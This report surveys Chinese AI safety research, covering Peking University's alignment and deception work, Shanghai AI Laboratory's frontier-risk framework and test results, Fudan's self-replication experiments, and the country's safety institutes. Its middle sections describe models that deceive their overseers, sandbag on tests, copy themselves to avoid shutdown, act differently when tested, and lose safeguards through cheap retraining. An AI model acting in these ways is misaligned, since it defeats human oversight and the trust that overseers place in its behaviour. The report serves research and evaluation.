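The survey gathered ideas that had developed mostly in English-speaking countries, such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted), power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Some of these ideas had circulated mainly on blogs and in technical reports. Ji and colleagues wrote it for beginners and set up a website with tutorials and reading lists.

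The survey's co-authors probably helped its reception in China. They included Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Zhu Song-Chun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. A student who wanted to work on loss of control could now cite a survey by some of the country's best-known computer scientists. Three members of Concordia AI were also co-authors, so the organisation helped define the field it tracks.

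Tianjin University's language laboratory had released its own survey of language-model alignment a month earlier, organised around the older division between "outer" alignment (giving a system the right objective) and "inner" alignment (making sure it pursues that objective). Ji and colleagues thought those terms were ambiguous. The Peking University survey's effect on Chinese readers is hard to measure, especially because it is in English, but researchers elsewhere have used its framework. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), for instance, discusses its argument in terms of the four RICE objectives.

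### Aligner: correcting answers from outside

RLHF is expensive, and only people with access to a model's weights can use it. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the original model alone and training a small second model to correct its answers. They collected about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a correction written by GPT-4, Llama 2 or a person. They first trained the small model to copy answers unchanged, so that it would not rewrite good ones needlessly, and then trained it to make the corrections.

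The group added the same corrector to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With a 7-billion-parameter corrector, GPT-4's scores rose by 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness. Gains were small when the original model was already careful. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, harmlessness improved by 2.4% on one test and 4.1% on another, and helpfulness fell by 6.6% on the second test.

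The paper gives two averages for the gain in helpfulness across the 11 models, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results. Both can be calculated from the same table. The 68.9% figure is the average for empathy and for reasoning about dialogues, and the 21.9% figure is the average for helpfulness on two sets of safety questions. The lower figure is a better guide to what the corrector does when safety is at stake.

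Ji and colleagues estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF would take 22.5 times the resources needed to train the 7-billion-parameter corrector. But the corrector adds computation each time the model is used, because every answer has to pass through a second model. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a follow-up, corrects each sentence as the original model writes it, so that the rest of the answer can build on the correction.

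Aligner suits a company that offers a chatbot through its own website, where users can't avoid the corrector. It is much less useful for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the original model without the corrector and doesn't need to retrain it.

### Why safety training wears off

Researchers knew by 2023 that a little further training could undo a model's safeguards. One team, which included researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had removed the safeguards from several open models with 100 harmful examples and an hour on one GPU. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues tried to explain why this was so easy.

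Their explanation starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because a word it gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, while a word it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The number of bits a model needs to store a dataset therefore shows how well it has learned the data.

Let *D*₁ be the huge collection of text from the model's original training, *D*₂ the much smaller set used to align it, and *D*₃ a still smaller set that someone adds later. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model fits *D*₁ and *D*₂. As *D*₃ grows, both get worse, but at different rates:

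dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*), with *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| and *l* = |*D*₃|/|*D*₂|

The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant". If the original training data is 10,000 times the size of the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the original data. Ji and colleagues call this property "elasticity". They compare the larger dataset to a stiff spring and the smaller one to a soft spring, joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the soft spring does nearly all of the stretching.

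The researchers looked for two effects in real models. The first, "resistance", is a tendency to stay close to the original training. To test for it, they fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama series and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The first direction produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different sets of answers, so part of the gap could be because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

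The tests of "rebound" are more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than the others'. The same thing happened when the task was to write positive film reviews. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, and in versions of one small model that had gone through more of its original training.

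The explanation for why models "resist" requires only a large difference in the amount of data, not a model that wants to keep its old behaviour. It also depends on some strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, although developers use them one after another, and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. The experiments used models with no more than 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the effect keeps growing in the largest models.

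If they are right, adding more safety examples at the end of training is a poor way to protect a model that other people can retrain. They suggest removing harmful material from the original training data, which they admit is expensive, or finding methods that change a model more deeply. They also warn that cheap ways of reversing alignment would make releasing models openly more dangerous. When the group published BeaverTails, it acknowledged that someone could use the dataset's unsafe examples to train a harmful model. A year later, the group did this itself to test rebound.

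### Deception

BeaverTails and Safe RLHF deal mainly with harmful requests. In 2025 the group focused more on models that mislead the people who use or test them, which is closer to the problem of loss of control. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) describes how to train a model to check its own reasoning for signs of deception. On the DeceptionBench test, this training reduced the model's tendency to deceive by 43.8% compared with the ordinary version.

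The reduction is useful, but much of the deception remained. Self-checking is also a weak safeguard against the most worrying case, a model that has learned to mislead its overseers, because such a model could also learn to write reassuring checks.

In November 2025 the group released a second large survey, *AI Deception* (2025). It defines deception by its effects, which avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. A signal is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that differs from the model's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the model. For example, a sales agent deceives a customer if its database shows 40 free seats but it says only one is left, and the customer buys at once, which raises the agent's score. If the agent gave the wrong number because it had no access to the database, that would be an ordinary error,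 or "hallucination".

The definition still depends partly on mental terms, since it refers to what the model "believes". In the sales example, researchers can look at the database, but in most cases they would have to infer the belief from the model's other answers or its internal activations, which is much less certain.

According to the survey, deception requires an incentive from training, enough capability, and a trigger such as weak supervision. The survey also describes deception as hard to remove with RLHF and similar methods, because a model may learn only to look aligned. This criticism also applies to Safe RLHF because its raters see only the answers. A misleading answer that seems helpful and harmless would get a high reward and a low cost.

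The experiments the survey reviews show that models deceive in particular circumstances, which is a good reason for concern. They do not establish the survey's stronger claims that deception is inevitable in systems with enough capability and incentive, and that it cannot be removed without damaging a model's intelligence.

### How original is the programme?

The group took many of its materials from abroad. Most of the BeaverTails prompts came from Anthropic's collection of attacks on its own chatbot, and some came from a 2023 dataset by Sun and colleagues, probably the one Tsinghua's CoAI group released. The answers came from an American model, and GPT-4 served as a judge. Aligner follows Anthropic's standard of "helpful, honest and harmless". The first survey mostly organises foreign work, and American and British researchers had long worried about deceptive alignment before the group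 took it up.

Other Chinese groups also work on problems that researchers abroad posed first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an Alibaba paper in which two strong models debate to help a weaker one supervise them. The paper combines two lines of research that began at OpenAI.

The group's methods build on earlier work but add new ideas. Anthropic already had data on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and control theorists already used the Lagrange multiplier λ. The group's background in safe reinforcement learning helped it see that the two should be combined. As far as Ji and colleagues knew, no one had ranked the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness before, and a comparison with a single combined ranking shows that this made a real difference. Elasticity is probably the group's most original idea, since it offers a general explanation for something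 others had only observed, but it is less well established than Safe RLHF.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) and the theoretical papers of 2025 and 2026 show that other researchers built on the work. This is better evidence of usefulness than of originality, because people will use a large free dataset even if its design is not new.

Chinese research is also hard to separate from foreign research. The deception survey's senior advisers included Robert Trager and Philip Torr of Oxford and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, Microsoft Research and Stanford, and included Dong Yinpeng of TSAIL. One contributor listed both Peking University and Anthropic as affiliations.

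The group has taken most of its questions from international alignment research and has developed its own answers to several of them. China's content rules had little visible influence on its choice of questions. BeaverTails is in English, takes its harm categories largely from earlier research on language models, and appeared three months before TC260 published the first draft of its list.

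## Frontier-risk evaluation in Shanghai: Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that builds its own language models, the InternLM series, and also tests leading Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities. The Peking University group, by contrast, mainly studied how to train models to behave well. Computer-security researchers at Fudan University have tested models for one dangerous ability, copying themselves, and reached a much more alarming conclusion than the laboratory did about two of the same models.

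### From harmful answers to dangerous abilities

The laboratory's early benchmarks tested what chatbots would say. *Flames* (2023) measures how well models' answers in Chinese match human values. Of its 1,000 public prompts, 429 concern safety in a narrow sense, 249 fairness, 201 morality, 75 data protection and 46 legality. The rest of the prompts were kept private. The paper reports results for 14 models and model families, including InternLM, GPT-4 and Claude.

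*SALAD-Bench* (2024) is larger, with about 30,000 questions in 66 categories, grouped into 16 tasks and six domains. It also includes a multiple-choice section and material for comparing ways of attacking and defending chatbots.

A model does well on tests like these by refusing or by giving a harmless answer. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if it did not refuse, so a high score indicates more danger. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents but gets the chemistry wrong will fail a benchmark of harmful answers, although it would be of little use to a poisoner. A strong model that refuses will pass, but it still has the knowledge, which a jailbreak or a little retraining may bring out.

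### The 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, first presented his "45-degree law" at WAIC in July 2024, according to Concordia AI. That December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Zhou co-wrote, set out the idea using a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Ideally, developers improve both at the same rate, producing a 45-degree line, though small departures are acceptable.

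In their view, actual development falls far below the line. Developers add safety measures only after they have built a model and found its weaknesses, and a defence made for image recognition rarely works for speech or text. Yang and colleagues call the resulting systems, which are powerful but fragile, "crippled AI". Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported that Zhou was still making this criticism in June 2026, when he argued in the official magazine of China's internet regulator that companies build models first and add guardrails later.

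The lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low, contains the "red lines", beyond which the consequences could be catastrophic and irreversible. Yang and colleagues took five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The five are autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, cyberattacks, deception and help with weapons. "Yellow lines" are meant to give earlier warning. A model below them needs only basic testing, while one above them needs stricter safeguards.

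The 45-degree line has a basic flaw as a measurement, because neither axis has a unit. Anyone can make the line steeper or flatter by changing the scale of one axis. Developers could measure capability by exam scores or by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and safety by refusals or by resistance to attack. Each choice would give a different angle, so nobody can say whether a particular model is on the line until developers agree on which measures to use.

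Even if researchers agreed on units for measuring safety and capability, equal progress in both might not be enough. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to go badly wrong, but does ten times as much damage when it does. Its expected harm is five times as high. Once a model's failures can be catastrophic, safety may have to improve much faster than capability.

The principle works better as a statement of priorities, and Yang and colleagues call it a "guiding principle". It also fits with how Chinese officials pair development with safety. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning agency, cited it at WAIC in 2025 as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

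Yang and colleagues also sorted safety techniques into three layers, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". In the lowest layer, developers train a model on examples of good answers or remove unwanted knowledge from it. In the middle layer, people intervene, for example by giving feedback, as in RLHF, or by changing a model's inner workings to see the effect. In the top layer, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Yang and colleagues put OpenAI's o1, then one of the most advanced reasoning models, at the start of this layer because it did some policy and safety checks as it reasoned. The ladder is a useful way to classify methods, but a model could use techniques from all three layers and still be unsafe.

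### SafeWork-R1 and R²AI

In July 2025 the laboratory presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model for text and images, as evidence that safety and capability can improve together. Its developers started from an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and trained it further with a procedure called SafeLadder. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes SafeLadder as reinforcement learning in stages, in which several automatic checkers judge the model's answers by different principles. The model can search and reflect before it answers, and users can edit its written reasoning to correct it.

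*SafeWork-R1* (Wang, 2025) reported results 46.54% better than the Alibaba model's on safety benchmarks and 13.45% better on seven general benchmarks. These figures come from the model's own developers, and one of the safety benchmarks, FLAMES, was the laboratory's own test.

The figures also illustrate the problem with units. Plotted as percentages, they give a line at about 74 degrees, far above the ideal line. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper on the laboratory's principle, says that developers who go above the ideal line may hold back innovation unnecessarily. But two percentages can't show that SafeWork-R1 is too safe, because the angle depends on the units. Dividing the safety gain by about 3.5 would put the model exactly on the ideal line.

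More important, both scores went up. Developers have often found that safety training makes a model less useful, a problem that Safe RLHF and TSAIL's STAIR also tried to solve. SafeWork-R1 is good evidence that this loss is avoidable, at least on these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that safety training improves capability, because extra training in reasoning often raises general scores anyway. The best test would compare SafeWork-R1 with a copy of the Alibaba model given the same amount of training without the safety part.

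*R²AI* extends the idea from training to the whole life of a system. The name stands for "resistant and resilient": a system should withstand known threats and recover from unexpected ones. In the proposed design, a fast model handles ordinary requests safely and a slower one reasons about difficult cases. Developers expose both to simulated attacks in a "safety wind tunnel", and real-world experience leads to further changes. TSAIL's work on worst-case robustness suggests that such testing is only as good as the attacks it simulates.

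### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The laboratory had meanwhile begun to turn the red and yellow lines into something developers could apply. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, which describes the framework as China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI. Concordia AI is judging its own work, but the framework is more specific than the safety commitments Chinese companies had signed seven months earlier. It gives developers guidelines for identifying risks, setting thresholds, reducing the risks and deciding who is responsible for them.

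The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk, each with its own source:

| Risk | Source of the threat |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the developer |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine human control |
| Accidents | Mistakes by operators, or misjudgements by a model, in critical systems |
| Systemic risks | A mismatch between the technology and social, economic or legal institutions |

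Loss of control includes a gradual decline in human oversight as well as a system that actively works against that oversight. These risks are much closer to the concerns of international frontier safety research than TC260's 31 content-related risks.

In the framework, a red line is an outcome that society should not tolerate, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to one. To define them, evaluators consider the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need. A capability score alone is not enough to judge how risky a model is, because the same hacking skill is more dangerous when a well-funded state group uses it than when a curious student does.

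The lines divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Early warning | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The laboratory can rate a model from Alibaba or OpenAI, but it cannot make the company adopt these responses.

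The response for the yellow zone also assumes that the developer controls deployment, which is not the case for open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion to version 2.0 of the framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.AI). They write that many of the measures in version 2.0 depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. For open models, they recommend more cautious thresholds before release, and they consider society's ability to withstand the harm in addition to the environment, the threat and the model's abilities.

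This change is sensible, but it leaves developers with a difficult choice. If a developer's model reaches the yellow zone and the developer can't make safeguards that survive retraining, it can reliably control deployment only by withholding the weights.

### What the 2025 tests found

The laboratory applied the framework to 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and ten were Western. Thirteen of the 18, including all the Chinese ones, were open models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line:

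| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking-contest tasks and carrying out attacks independently | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developer's aim while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy without human supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
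| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Dangerous knowledge, refusals and finding errors in laboratory work | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

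The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because collusion counts as a systemic risk, which depends on more than the abilities of a single model. None of the seven areas is in the accidents category.

The cyber result covers the risk that a model could help a moderately skilled attacker work faster and the risk that it could carry out a whole attack by itself. The laboratory tested the first with professional-level hacking contest tasks, including 40 from CyBench, an existing benchmark. Contest tasks are easy to mark because they have a clear goal and a known solution, but each usually tests only one skill. The laboratory therefore used more realistic tests for independent attacks.

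The biological and chemical result is the least certain and probably the most important. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and it wanted a more detailed study of the possible threats before drawing a firmer conclusion. Its tests of dangerous knowledge measured both what a model knew and whether it refused to answer. For an open model, the knowledge matters more, because the Peking University group's "rebound" experiments suggest that refusals are easy to train away.

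A yellow rating for persuasion is harder to interpret because the size of an opinion shift does not show how the model achieved it. The laboratory's definition of the risk emphasizes hidden or unfair influence, often against a person's interests. But a model can also change someone's mind with accurate facts and fair arguments, and some of the models in the yellow zone may have done only that.

The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually fallen in newly released models. Capability was clearly rising in general, and if it was also rising in these areas, development there was moving away from the 45-degree line. This is probably the report's best support for Zhou's criticism of the industry.

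The report also has numbers for the capability axis, but they are relative. For each benchmark, the laboratory rescaled a model's score *s* using the lowest and highest scores among the models it tested:

rescaled score = (*s* − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

The laboratory rescaled the scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. It then averaged them, usually giving half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks for a particular area of risk.

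On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 77.6%. Scores ranged from 52.6%, for the smallest Llama model, to 97.8%, so GPT-4o's rescaled score was (77.6 − 52.6)/(97.8 − 52.6), or 0.55. If the laboratory had left out the small Llama model, the lowest score would have been 66.2% and GPT-4o's rescaled score would have dropped to 0.36. Such a scale is suitable for comparing models within one report, but not for measuring whether safety and capability have improved at the same rate from year to year.

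The list of models omits InternLM, which the laboratory developed itself. FLAMES had included it, and an outside team could test it more convincingly than the laboratory could. But the omission leaves it unclear what the laboratory would do if one of its own models entered the yellow zone.

### The 2026 edition

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas and tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese models from six companies, so the new edition represented Chinese industry much better than the old one, though it included no DeepSeek or InternLM models. No model appears in both editions, and many of the tests changed, so comparing the two does not show how risk has developed.

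Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios to their tests of independent cyberattacks, bringing the total to 32 environments. In the hacking contests, the models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated program analysis. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at finding their own mistakes. These limits applied to models available by the end of January 2026 and may not have lasted long. By August, the risk indices on Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform were several times higher than before, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

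The new reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones in tests where models tried to persuade other models. Liu and colleagues developed a training method that makes a model harder to persuade, reducing shifts in opinion by as much as 62.36% without harming general abilities. The method might stop one agent from manipulating another, but it would not protect a person from a manipulative chatbot.

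In the deception experiments, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too when only 1% to 5% of the examples used to retrain them were bad, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". Reducing the share of bad examples made models slightly more honest but did not solve the problem. TC260 allows up to 4% of a sample of training data to be unacceptable, which looks generous by comparison, although its rule covers different kinds of bad data and a different stage of training.

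Liu and colleagues also studied "misevolution", in which agents develop unsafe behavior as they store memories and make their own tools. An agent might remember a shortcut that earned a good score and use it again where it does harm, or reuse a tool that contains malicious code. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. However, agents running on the program OpenClaw did not seem to become less safe when they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

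The 2026 edition did not update the biological and chemical tests, so the most serious uncertainty of 2025 remains unresolved. The overview table also no longer gives a zone for each test, so it is harder for developers to tell which of the framework's responses applies. Liu and colleagues instead put more effort into remedies, including a contest between attacking and defending agents that helped repair software flaws.

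Version 2.0 of the framework keeps the red and yellow lines. According to Tse and colleagues, it has specific red lines for areas including cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

### Fudan's claim about self-replication

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had made working copies of themselves without human help. The system based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%. Both were open models and weaker than the best ones of the time. According to Pan and colleagues, the systems could also use copying to avoid being shut down and to create chains of copies.

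The group comes from computer security, a field that has long dealt with worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. This may explain why the group treated replication as dangerous whatever the program's aims. Security researchers also tend to ask whether an attack is possible before they ask how likely it is.

Earlier evaluators had tested models on parts of the self-replication task and concluded that the models lacked the planning, problem-solving and persistence to finish it. According to a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), the Fudan test was the first to cover the whole task. This is an advantage because an agent that fails at one step may find another way to reach the goal.

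However, the set-up made the task much easier than escaping from a company's computers would be. An open model's weights are ordinary files that anyone may copy, whereas a closed model would first have to get its weights out of a guarded system. The researchers also gave the models suitable tools and the goal of copying themselves. A copy in the outside world would need powerful computers, a way to pay for or break into them, and a way to avoid detection. The success rates therefore show what these models could do when people asked them to copy themselves and nobody tried to stop them. They provide little evidence about whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions, or how long its copies would survive.

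Pan and colleagues nevertheless warned that AI systems might take over more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people. Their experiments showed that one step in this scenario was easier than many developers had thought, but most of the other steps remained untested.

The 18 models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 included the two that the Fudan group had evaluated. The laboratory rated both green for self-replication, meaning that normal release and monitoring were enough, seven months after the Fudan group had said they were past a red line. The only models it rated yellow were reasoning models, and neither of these two is a reasoning model.

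Differences between the tests may account for part of this disagreement, but the two teams also meant different things by "red line". For the Fudan group, a model crosses the line by showing that it can copy itself. This is close to Yang and colleagues' list, which includes autonomous replication. In the laboratory's later framework, a model crosses the line only when this ability combines with an environment and a source of threat that could lead to an intolerable outcome. The framework's definition is better for judging how much danger a model poses today, since copying a freely available file on a test machine harms nobody. The Fudan definition gives earlier warning. It is also simpler to apply, because evaluators don't have to agree on how events might unfold outside the test.

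The choice of definition matters most for open models. A red rating calls for suspension, but by the time of the Fudan study, anyone could already download both models. Tse and colleagues nonetheless leave loss of control out of the risks they consider specific to open models, because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases this risk. The Fudan results do not disprove this, because the group did not compare open and closed models under equal conditions. But open release removes one obstacle to replication, the need to steal the weights, and lets anyone retrain a model to resist shutdown.

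The Fudan group has also reported that some models behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested. If so, a green rating could make a model look safer than it is.

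## Institutes, funding and careers

In 2021, the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen and several colleagues published an article on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both men sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. The article's summary of possible approaches to alignment drew on *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the article cited other standard Western works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some senior Chinese scientists therefore knew the field's main arguments before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though one article is little evidence of how many of their colleagues took those arguments seriously.

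The state was also paying for research on interpretable AI before ChatGPT. This research has many uses besides controlling advanced AI. A hospital may want to know why a program flagged a scan, for example, or a bank why a program refused a loan. This may be why Concordia AI still found no major state investment in safety research, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

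### Conferences and joint statements

Huang was also a senior figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed institute that develops AI and holds one of China's leading AI conferences. In June 2023, the conference had a full day of speeches on the risks of AGI for the first time, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for cooperation with China in his speech. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published later by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveys Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American safety institutes. It describes BAAI mainly as a promoter of international cooperation, with some technical safety work of its own.

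BAAI was closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

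The London statement of April 2026 warned that within a year, groups with limited technical ability could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) summarised it in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title calls for preventing AI-driven attacks from doing widespread harm.

Signing a statement demands little of a scientist, but the IDAIS meetings have had at least one traceable effect, since Shanghai AI Laboratory later adapted their red lines for its testing framework.

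Some of the same people also proposed what share of AI resources should go to safety. In November 2023, Zhang wanted companies to devote 10% of their AI capital to it, and Lee Kai-Fu, who had founded an AI start-up that year, suggested at least a fifth of researchers should work on it. Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international call for it to receive a third of AI research and development funding. These proposals are hard to compare because each takes a share of something different. A company that adopted one would also have to decide whether to count staff who filter political content.

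### CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. The idea of a Chinese one came up publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. In the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what looked like competing bids to be the national institute.

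The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its public debut at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two bodies under the industry ministry, the testing institute CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues thought it might provide administrative support, or represent industrial development as a counterweight to the safety specialists.

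A network spared the government from having to choose one institution over the others. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The British institute was a new body, and the differences are large:

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government organisation | Network of eight existing institutions, with an unclear relationship to the government |
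| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | No separate budget that Singer and colleagues could find |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff that they could find |
| Testing of models | Yes | None of its own, though some members test models |
| Main purpose | Testing, research and international work | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also tests models and does research. CnAISDA has no visible power to require Chinese companies to submit models for testing. Its founding document encourages governments to spend more on safety research and calls for warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks", but it allots no money and sets no thresholds.

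CnAISDA's website listed a telephone number and address at Tsinghua. It was in English only, which fits a body meant mainly for foreigners. The body's name also differs by language, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. China had not been among the ten founding members of an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, and DigiChina thought this was at least partly because China had no such institute.

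Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. That July, Huo Fupeng, head of one of the agency's centres, spoke at CnAISDA's session of WAIC, according to Wang Miao (汪淼) of the technology site IT Home (2025). His appearance makes the guess a little more plausible, but officials speak at many events their agencies do not fund.

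At the same session, members of the network presented safety commitments for Chinese companies. A year later CnAISDA organised a private discussion of testing and standards for critical infrastructure, as Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports. Such meetings can be valuable, particularly if foreign governments would otherwise have no one to contact. But CnAISDA's launch is evidence of political support and international ambition, not of increased research capacity.

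### Beijing's institutes and the standards committee

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) opened in September 2024. It is not a member of CnAISDA, although its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at a member institution, the Institute of Automation. Zeng had briefed the UN Security Council on extinction risks from AI, and in September 2024 he showed a slide at the UN with a name almost identical to the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted. Singer and colleagues describe Beijing-AISI as a municipal version of a safety institute that appears to test Chinese models. According to Concordia AI, in 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an agent program that had spread rapidly in China.

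The Institute of Automation also leads a Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. "Superalignment" usually means aligning systems more capable than their human overseers. One professor can belong to a university department, a municipal institute, a key laboratory and a national network at once, so the number of new institutions is a poor guide to the number of researchers.

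In March 2026, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, announced an AI safety working group. The group probably has more influence over companies than any of these institutes, because TC260's standards specify what companies should test. Previously, a TC260 group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing handled most of the committee's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen chairs the new group, and his four deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a centre that evaluates IT security, and CAICT.

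At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026 were more immediate: agents, guardrails, chatbots that imitate people, data protection, and methods for grading AI applications and companies' security. Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control, but loss of control does not appear on the list. Zhou's concerns may still shape the group's longer plan, which is not yet published.

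### The safety hub at Tsinghua

In July 2026, shortly before WAIC, Tsinghua University's College of AI opened the "Qingzhi" AI safety hub, which has closer ties to the Western research community. The university's news for that month lists the launch alongside an international symposium. Nathan Labenz attended the launch and described the day on The Cognitive Revolution.

The hub's founding board has five members, including a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua. The hub plans to host visiting researchers from abroad and to pay for its students to visit similar centres in other countries. Speakers described Constellation, in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. Both are shared workplaces where researchers from different organisations meet. The speakers also credited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research and other British and American evaluators.

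Sending students to a foreign safety centre for several months invests in people more directly than CnAISDA does, because they may come back with a research topic, co-authors and a reason to stay in the field. The organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz thought it was philanthropic but admitted that he had not fully understood its source. He gave no amount and found no other coverage in English that readers could use to check his account. If he is right, private donors have begun to pay for Chinese safety research at a leading university. The money may instead have come from companies, whose interests would be rather different from those of donors.

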